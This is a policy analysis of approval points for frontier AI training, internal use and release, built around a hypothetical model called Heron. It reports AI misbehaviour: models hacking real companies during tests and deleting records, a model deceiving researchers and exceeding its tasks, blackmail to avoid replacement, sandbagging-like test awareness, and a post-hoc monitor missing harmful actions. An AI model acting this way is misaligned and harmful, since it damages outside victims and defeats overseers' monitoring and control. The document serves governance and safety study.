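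GPT-4's programming score may also have been easy to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, results got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method also mattered, and one common-sense quiz improved smoothly in one team's experiments but erratically in another's. Many of the models were far smaller than frontier models, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make forecasts more reliable.

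*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, also calls the record mixed, but it reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same. Larkfield's forecast should therefore be fairly good if Heron is a larger version of its last model. It should be worse if Heron uses a new mix of data, which is when the panel most needs a forecast.

Outsiders have had some success predicting models' scores from large collections of public results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute should not exceed. They fitted this ceiling to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of six tests, the share of new models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage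 points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the ceiling for their compute.

The 2% is an error in the share of models under the ceiling, and gives little indication of how far a particular model's score will be from its forecast. A ceiling that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6%, compared with 2.2% for the one that used it. Zhang and colleagues also ran this check only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, and a frontier run usually uses more.

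*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in forecasts of the scores themselves. Using 38 models, it forecast the best later results on six tests from the data available at earlier dates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean square) was between 0.105 and 0.197 for forecasts based on training compute, depending on the method, and between 0.082 and 0.125 for forecasts based on release date. By these results, Larkfield's planned release date for Heron would have been a slightly better guide than its training compute, probably because the date also reflects progress in training methods.

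Suppose the panel thinks a score above 60% on a hacking test would make a model too dangerous to build, and Larkfield forecasts 50% for Heron. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the chance that Heron will score above 60% is about 11% with the most accurate of these methods and 31% with the least accurate. The error estimates come from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so a forecast of hacking skill could easily be less accurate.

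A model's score also depends on the software around it. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on real programming tasks from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, using simple tools, while the best public set-up got 62.2% from the same model. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% with simple tools and 87% with elaborate ones. They warned that both forecasts might be too low because they left out gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

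ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model must find its way through unfamiliar environments, shows how quickly a baseline can become out of date. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted that month in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a panel had approved a run in March because models were very poor at this kind of task, its reason would have been badly out of date within eight months.

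Outsiders have too little public data to do much better. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, an evaluation group. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. None of the sample's closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. Companies know their own figures, so a panel would depend on the applicant for its most important evidence.

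An approval point could make forecasts more useful over time. Before training, each applicant could submit a predicted range for every test, and evaluators could publish how often the results fell within those ranges. After a few models, the panel would know whose forecasts to trust, though the first panels would have no such record.

### How companies can stay under the line

A training compute threshold, measured in FLOP, is supposed to catch powerful models, but developers have methods for getting more capability from the same compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much they can gain and proposes a fix for each method.

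| Method | Estimated effect | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| More computing for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more saves about 100 times the training compute; in maths and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times more saves 1,000 to 10,000 times | Convert the excess into training compute and count it |
| Further training of an existing model | A general improvement becomes detectable at about 14.4% of the original compute | Count further training once it exceeds 15% |
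| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower the line tenfold, or cover the new model whenever its teacher was above the line |
| Enlarging a smaller trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the line to between a half and a fifth of its usual value |

These figures are rough. They are based mostly on experiments from 2022 to 2024, few of which were designed to measure such savings. Pistillo and Villalobos ask for better estimates.

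Inference compute is the computing a model uses to answer a request. By these estimates, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU line, could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ if its owner used 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute on each answer. The expense would limit this loophole for a service with millions of users, but much less for a company that wants a few very good answers from its own model, or for an attacker with one valuable target.

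Further training is awkward to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, but favours leaving this stage out of the count because it usually takes only about 1% of the computing and companies repeat it many times. California and the EU count it. Under the EU's guidelines, an outside company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Heron, that is nearly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost six times California's threshold. A panel could avoid some of these problems by approving a total that includes all later rounds, such as 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and requiring a new application for anything beyond it.

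In distillation, a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to teach a marketable model that stays under the regulatory threshold. A law that applies only when a model goes on the market could miss the large model. Requiring approval before training has the advantage of covering that model, but it would still miss a small company that distils a rival's model.

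A developer could also spread a run over many data centres so that no single site looks large. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of getting caught. This is plausible for a large American company that has to file a report, but less reassuring when the lie would avoid a ban or the developer is a foreign state.

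A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time, even if no one evades it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better methods had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 10²⁶. The largest runs also grow about fourfold a year, by Heim and Koessler's figures, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Erben and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold regularly so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

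Defenders of thresholds acknowledge most of these faults. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. They defend it as a first filter because companies can estimate it before training, it costs little to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. Transformer adds that regulators need some way to choose which models to test, and that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin small companies. If inference or later training becomes more important, a law can count those too.

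In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that companies are turning from larger pre-training runs to models that reason for longer when they answer, so laws based on the size of the run may fail just as the risks grow. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, though they still consider compute the best proxy available before release.

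The defence of a compute threshold works well for duties to report and test. If the threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the company fills in forms and pays for some evaluations. The defence works less well for approval, because the same mistake could delay a run by months and companies have a much stronger reason to stay just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a company must take, and refusing a run because of its size would be a much stronger step than requiring safety measures.

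### The case for refusing

Training runs can be controlled through a licence, a cap or a prohibition. Under a licence, an authority judges each run, as the citizen panel would. A cap, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota, sets a size that nobody may exceed. A prohibition, such as the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, rules out a kind of system.

The prohibition covers the ability its supporters fear, but it is hard to apply to a planned training run. If forecasts can miss by 10 or 20 points on an ordinary test, nobody can say with much confidence whether Heron will outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A cap is easy to apply, but it corresponds less closely to the ability supporters fear as methods improve. Enforcing a prohibition would probably require a cap.

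The main argument for stopping a dangerous model at the training stage is that a refusal works without any further safeguards. If Heron's weights never exist, nobody can steal them, use them inside the company, distil them or publish them. The panel does not have to trust Larkfield's tests or its ability to contain the model.

Enforcement is also easier at this stage. Very few companies can afford a frontier run, and they need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide. An inspector can count chips in a data centre much more easily than judge whether a finished model has hidden behaviour.

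Finally, some objections to a model do not depend on its test results. A panel might decide that no company should build a machine intended to replace most human work, or that the race should slow down whatever the next model is like. People who hold these views want to stop Heron from being built, so a decision at release would come too late.

### The case against

One objection is that the panel would have too little to judge. Applications for a disastrous model and a harmless one could look almost the same, with similar chips, similar data and overlapping forecasts. The panel would then either approve nearly everything, which would make the process a formality, or refuse everything above some size, which a cap could achieve without 200 people having to meet. This objection is strong against judging each run separately but weaker against asking a panel to set the cap, because that decision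 is about the pace of AI in general and needs no forecast for a particular model.

Refusing a training run also means losing whatever good the model would have done. In the previous section's example, Heron was safe nine times out of ten, so a panel that refuses such runs will usually stop a useful model. The loss is hard to see because nobody can name the patients an unbuilt model would have helped. A panel that hears only about possible disasters will probably underestimate this loss.

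A permit to train applies to a place or a company, so Larkfield could avoid it by renting chips in another country or setting up a subsidiary there. The EU avoids part of this problem by attaching its duties to models on its market, wherever companies train them. A panel's government could similarly bar from its market any model trained without approval. This would give Larkfield a reason to apply, but the government would have to enforce its training rule at release, when the model already exists. How easily companies can move runs also depends on who can get advanced chips. Caputo regards American export controls on these chips as the tougher part of US frontier AI policy. A group of countries that controlled the chips could enforce a cap much better than one country acting alone.

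A cap may also make AI progress harder to monitor. If companies cannot train larger models, they will put more effort into inference, distillation and better training methods, all of which are less visible than a giant data centre. When the cap ends, the first large run will combine the extra size with several years of better methods, and the jump could be larger than any that gradual scaling would have produced. Researchers could use the same years to improve safety, so this objection is not decisive, but anyone who imposes a cap should plan how to lift it.

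### What each answer leaves behind

A refusal before training is easy to reverse in principle, because Larkfield keeps its data and its plan and can apply again next year with a better forecast. If methods keep improving at the same rate, the same result will take half as much computing after nine months. But Larkfield can't recover the lost time, or its position if a rival has gone ahead.

Unless someone lowers the 10²⁶ line, a refusal also delays Heron's abilities more than it prevents them. Heron is at about 17 times that line, so the compute needed to match it would have to halve slightly more than four times. If each halving takes nine months, Larkfield could reach the same level of ability in about three years with a run too small to need approval. The nine-month figure comes from older studies, and the true period could be shorter now that AI helps with the research.

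An approval is much harder to take back. The panel can stop the run on day 40, and Larkfield can delete the weights if it is willing and nobody has copied them. But its engineers will keep what they have learned, and stopping becomes more expensive each week. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million. At the same price per operation, Heron would cost about $1.7 billion.

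Larkfield can also use the approval to argue for release. If Heron turns out as forecast, Larkfield can say that the panel knew what it was approving, and that refusing now would punish the company for keeping its word. Investors may have lent money expecting the approval to lead to release. This complaint is fair if the panel never explained what its approval covered.

The panel could protect itself by stating in the approval that permission to train does not guarantee permission to release, and by listing the results that would count against release, such as a score above 60% on the hacking test. It should do this before the run starts, when neither the panel nor Larkfield knows whether Heron will produce any of those results.

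## Internal use between training and release

Suppose Larkfield gets permission to train Heron, finishes it in March and applies for release in October. If only training and release need approval, Larkfield's staff can use Heron for almost anything in the seven months between. The panel approved the training run based on a forecast, and it will not see test results until Larkfield applies for release. Larkfield may also never apply, in which case no panel would consider Heron's release. It could keep Heron to itself and make money from the software, drug designs or trades that Heron helps to produce.

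In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their models internally more. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build the next one, so the leading company can extend its lead, and it may not want to share that advantage with customers. They think some of the most advanced models may only ever be used inside the companies that own them.

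There is little public evidence about current practice. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, and that these systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, hacking and biotechnology. Stix and colleagues cite Google's use of AI to write more than a quarter of its new code as an early sign of wide internal use, but that figure does not separate unreleased models from released ones.

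Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had an unreleased research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models. It also disclosed that it had searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training tasks and AI agents' work for break-ins by its models. Many of these transcripts may have come from released models, but they show how much AI activity one company can generate without any customers.

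### How harm can arise inside the company

Someone could steal the weights, which would be much like an open-weight release to a single hostile user. Acharya and Delaney think the industry's security probably could not stop the most capable attackers, including states. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in April that its Mythos models were capable enough to attract such attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Restricting internal use would help a little, because fewer people and programs would need access, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist.

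Insiders could misuse Heron. An employee might use it for fraud, or executives might use it to gain power over markets or politics. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned about a company accumulating power this way without anyone outside noticing. They think companies could plausibly run internal models with incomplete safeguards, but acknowledge there is no public evidence either way. Anthropic has since disclosed that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests this can happen.

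The model could also cause harm on its own. Acharya and Delaney describe a model that runs unauthorised copies of itself on company servers or leaks itself outside the company. These are predictions about future systems. A more ordinary danger, which has already occurred, is that a model does damage while pursuing the task it was given.

Finally, a flawed model could help to build a flawed successor. In the worst case, Heron would secretly pursue aims that Larkfield never intended and sabotage the next model's training. This is also a prediction, but carelessness could have a similar effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. If Heron leaves loopholes in the training tasks it writes for its successor, it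 could unintentionally make the successor more reckless. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the tests, in which a model attacks a fictional company to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

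The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents and seven test runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) covers Meta's case, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) covers Google's.

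| Model | Outcome | Had the company released it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | No |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on concluding that they were real | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a real company and deleted records | Unconfirmed |
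| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into another company's systems | Probably not |
| Google, a Gemini model | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped on finding that they were real | Probably not |

Only incidents involving unreleased models show what can go wrong between training and release. Two of Anthropic's four cases clearly involved such models. The other two happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, but a company can repeat such tests on a model that is already public. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, which would put Meta's before release. However, Anthropic dates some of its own to January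 and April, so May may not be right for every case. Sabin describes Google's break-ins, also in May, as part of routine testing before deployment, but does not give the version of Gemini.

Constantin thinks the incidents reveal more about one supplier's faulty test environment than about four companies losing control of their models. Anthropic initially took a similar view. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation.

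By September, the company had changed its mind. It reran Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, roughly the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. In a separate British government test, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and also took unauthorised actions.

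The supplier's mistake gave the models access, but it doesn't fully explain what they did with it. Better containment would have prevented the four incidents in Anthropic's assessment but would not have fixed the models' recklessness, which could cause harm wherever a model has legitimate access to real systems, as it often does in internal use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both later models. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also found no sign that the models in the real incidents had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they had done, so the incidents are not evidence of deliberate sabotage.

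The delay in finding the break-ins may be the most worrying part for anyone designing an approval process. The January break-in came to light in August. Anthropic found the other three in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Google learned of its May incidents at the end of July and confirmed them publicly on 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

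### What existing rules cover

No law covered in the previous section requires permission for internal use. California requires only regular risk summaries, and the EU's duties may not apply to a model that isn't on the EU market. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the EU, and found that the word "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. Some texts include it explicitly. A regulator could build on this wording, but Larkfield would certainly argue that ambiguous wording excludes internal use.

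After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. It describes misconfigured test environments as unacceptable when the stakes are this high.

Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. One is insufficient control over training, containment and internal use before release, and the committee wants containment to be enforceable. It lists the lack of safety evidence before release as a separate gap, which supports the view that a check at release alone is not enough.

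Several of the other gaps would also make internal use hard to oversee. The government has no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, so Larkfield could refuse to let it examine Heron. Even new powers might not apply to Heron, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, largely outside British jurisdiction.

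The committee also holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. A citizen panel with a veto would take over part of that role, so Parliament would probably have to delegate the power explicitly.

### An earlier veto, a fourth approval point or inspection

Harm during internal use strengthens the case for approval before training, because a release panel meets too late to prevent it. In the earlier calculation, Heron was not worth training if a dangerous version would do enough harm before release. But the 2026 incidents would have been hard to predict from an application. Anthropic and Irregular both failed to notice the open connection, so an application written in good faith could have promised sealed tests. A training panel could require security measures and inspection, but it couldn't know whether they would work months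 later.

A fourth approval point, after initial tests but before internal use, would give the panel better evidence. Suppose a harmful Heron does 500 of damage before release, which made the staged plan worth about −2.5. Suppose also that 125 of this comes from testing and theft, and 375 from internal use after the tests. If the panel bars every model that fails the test, and the test catches 80% of harmful models, the expected harm before release falls from 50 to

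$$0.1 \times (125 + 0.2 \times 375) = 20.$$

The plan is then worth about +27.5, before subtracting the loss from delaying useful internal work. But if the full damage of 500 happened during the tests, the extra approval point would gain nothing.

The 2026 break-ins happened during tests. A panel that waits for test results before allowing internal use must let the tests run first, so this approval point would not have prevented any of the break-ins. They are evidence for stricter containment of tests, but only indirect evidence for a fourth approval point.

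The boundary of internal use is also unclear. Engineers have to run Heron to test it, and they may produce a slightly different version every week. If each version needed approval, the caseload would quickly overwhelm a part-time panel. It might be better to require approval only when Larkfield first gives Heron a new kind of permission, such as permission to change the company's own systems without a person checking, or to help train its successor. Even then, someone would have to verify that Larkfield wasn't granting these permissions without approval.

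Continuous inspection by specialists fits the evidence best, because the problems arose in day-to-day operation and went unnoticed. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. A separate Anthropic monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. An inspector would therefore have to test the monitoring as well as confirm that it exists.

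Outside scrutiny has already helped. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which staff found while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR. METR then agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The arrangement is voluntary and was made after the damage. A public inspector would need similar access from the start of testing, and the power to halt a test or withdraw a model from internal use.

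Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up an oversight board and a team to supervise internal use, and that they share information about capabilities and safety measures with government agencies. A team inside Larkfield could react quickly and would know its systems well, but it would still answer to Larkfield. The agencies would need enough expertise and legal power to challenge what Larkfield told them.

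### What a lay panel could add

A citizen panel could not do the daily inspection. In its large search, Anthropic sent 9.2 million transcripts to a second stage of review, which Claude carried out. If 200 panel members divided those transcripts and spent one minute on each, they would need about 96 eight-hour days. A panel would also be too slow to direct the response. Anthropic began its first review on a Thursday in July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. Nobody should have to wait for a panel to convene before stopping a model that is attacking another company.

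Secrecy is a further problem. Panel members would need to know how Larkfield guards the weights to judge the risk of theft, but the same details would help a thief. Larkfield could brief a small, vetted group, but vetting might make the panel less representative. If members got only a summary, they would have to trust whoever wrote it.

The panel could still set rules before internal use begins and leave inspectors to enforce them. It could decide how long Larkfield may use a finished model before the public learns that it exists, whether that model may work on its successor without human review, and which incidents Larkfield must disclose. The disclosure rule matters because engineers can establish what happened, but whether the public should know is not a technical question. Google decided that question alone when it chose not to publicise three break-ins.

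Lay members would also have a good claim to judge whether a company may keep a very powerful model for its own use. The main issue is how much power a private organisation should have, which members could consider without seeing the details of Heron's security. But they would have to know that Heron existed. If Larkfield had trained it below the threshold for approval, or before the rule took effect, the panel would find out only if the law also required companies to report the models they use internally.

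## Approving a first release

When Larkfield applies in October to release Heron, the panel no longer has to rely on a forecast, because people have tested Heron and panel members can watch it work. This evidence is much better than anything available before training, but most of it still comes from Larkfield.

### What the panel would receive

Larkfield's staff run capability tests to measure what Heron can do at its best, such as how many known software flaws it can exploit. Alignment tests check for bad tendencies, such as lying about failed work. In red-teaming, specialists, some from outside the company, act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. Safeguard tests measure how often Heron's refusals and the filters around it stop such attempts. Larkfield then writes up the results in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, and the panel would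 get a draft.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, from February 2026, gives an idea of how much a panel would have to read. It is more than 200 pages long and covers general ability, safeguards, honesty, alignment, the model's welfare, and dangerous skills in biology, hacking and AI research. At three minutes a page, reading it once would take over ten hours.

Much of the evidence is hard to follow without training. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, but the figure is for "pass@30", which counts a problem as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A panel member who took it for an ordinary success rate would overestimate the model's reliability, though not what an attacker willing to try repeatedly could achieve with it. Anthropic concluded that its hacking tests had become too easy for the model, so they could not show the limits of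 its ability.

Other parts need hardly any expertise. Anthropic's automatic tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so it asked 16 employees. None thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools, but their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. A lay panel can see that this evidence is the opinion of 16 people who work for the applicant, and can decide whether it is good enough. Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it.

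The developer also chooses what to leave out of a public report. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticizes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 for allowing this. Under that framework, a company would write its own safety rules, report on itself and decide what to redact. An annual audit would not catch omissions, because the auditor would check only whether the company followed its own rules. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator. This would also help a panel, because the regulator could tell members whether the redactions make the public report misleading.

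### Why good test results can mislead

If Heron writes a working attack on a bank, the panel knows that it can, but a failure shows only that these testers could not get it to succeed with these tools. Better tools can improve results a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on real programming tasks nearly doubled when it had better software around it. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, with about three weeks of access before release. METR warned in *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* that it had used only simple software and that more effort would probably raise the scores.

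Three weeks is longer than some evaluators have had. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but it gave no formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and Anthropic released the model without them.

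Models have been fairly good at recognising tests since at least 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

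Some models behave differently when they think a situation is real than when they think it is a test. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that this was probably a test.

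Those figures show a correlation, and the runs may have differed in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from experiments that intervened in the models' written reasoning. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not. The researchers also trained o3 against covert actions, which cut the rate from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that improvement probably came from the model recognising tests more often.

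Models can also make the opposite mistake, as in the 2026 break-ins, when they described the real internet as a simulation. An early version of Opus 4.6 carried out one of these break-ins. Anthropic discovered it only months after publishing the model's system card, so a panel approving the model in February could not have known about it.

A small adjustment to the earlier calculation shows how much this matters. There, a Heron that passed the release test had a 2.4% chance of being harmful. Suppose that 30% of harmful models recognise the test and behave well in it. The test then catches 56% of harmful models instead of 80%, and the chance that a Heron that passes is harmful becomes

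$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.44}{0.1 \times 0.44 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 5.2\%.$$

With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 2,000, full release is now worth about −8, and the panel should refuse even though Heron passed. The panel could not tell the two cases apart from the test score, which is the same in both. It would have to ask the testers how often the model suspected it was being tested, and what happened when they made the test more convincing or suppressed the suspicion.

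### A release that OpenAI called off

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company's reason was safety. Observers had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two related models, Sol and Luna, a couple of weeks later.

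In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond the tasks they had given it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). These faults would matter more in this model than in a simple chatbot, because customers would have left it to work alone.

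The case is good evidence that testing just before release can reveal something worth acting on, and that a company will sometimes act on it to its own disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that outside approval is unnecessary. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided that the model had not met it. If another company had released a model despite similar results, outsiders might never have found out.

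A panel that met in early September to consider an October release might have approved GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone saw the worst results. An approval should therefore come with a duty to report new findings until the day of release, and should lapse if they are bad enough. It should also cover only the exact version the testers examined. Larkfield could file a cryptographic fingerprint of Heron's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that an inspector can check that customers get the approved version.

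OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within about two months of shelving its predecessor. A panel that rejects Heron in October may likewise be asked to approve Heron 1.1 by Christmas. It would need to know what Larkfield had changed, because test results can be equally good whether the company fixed the fault or trained the model to hide it.

### Release approval in the United States

The United States has a voluntary arrangement for reviewing models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but asks companies to let the government examine some models first. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the White House scrapped an earlier draft in May that would have required 90 days of testing. The final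 version allows up to 30 days, less than some in the industry had expected, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure, in which national security agencies build secret tests of hacking ability and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating companies then give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, because developers do not fund them, and that the agencies still make the final decision.

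A citizen panel would fit badly into this procedure. Its members could not see the tests, and they would have to share a single month with the testers. The order also covers only hacking, so it would not help a panel worried about fraud or children's safety. Although the order is voluntary, the government has other powers. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models that same month, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

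Members of Congress want a firmer basis for release decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they work quite differently. OpenAI's framework, which Khan analysed, is a useful fourth comparison.

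| Arrangement | What it controls | Who tests | Who may block | If testers run out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | First release to trusted partners, by voluntary agreement | National security agencies | Nobody, under the order itself | The company can release |
| MONITOR Act | Release, which needs approval | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The model waits, unless the final law sets a deadline |
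| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use and release | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Depends on whether an unfinished test counts as a failure to meet the standard |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly disclosure, with an emergency power over development, internal use and release | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The company can release |
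| OpenAI's framework | Release, after a mandatory evaluation | A federal testing centre | Nobody | The company can release |

The last column may matter most. If a company can release its model when the testers miss a deadline, it has a reason to hand over awkward files late, and the testers have to choose which models to examine properly. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's framework, under which the evaluation can constrain a release only if the federal centre has enough staff to finish it. If the company must wait instead, the testers have no reason to hurry, and an underfunded agency could hold up useful products for months. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests.

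Of the three bills, MONITOR comes closest to creating the approval point a citizen panel would need, because it requires approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think it formalises what the Trump administration already does. SAFE AI would require models to meet federal safety standards, and evaluators would examine them before both internal use and release. This would close much of the gap between training and release that Larkfield could exploit. One sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy, describes a more modest aim in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): companies should be able to show that they have done their homework before a system goes into wide use.

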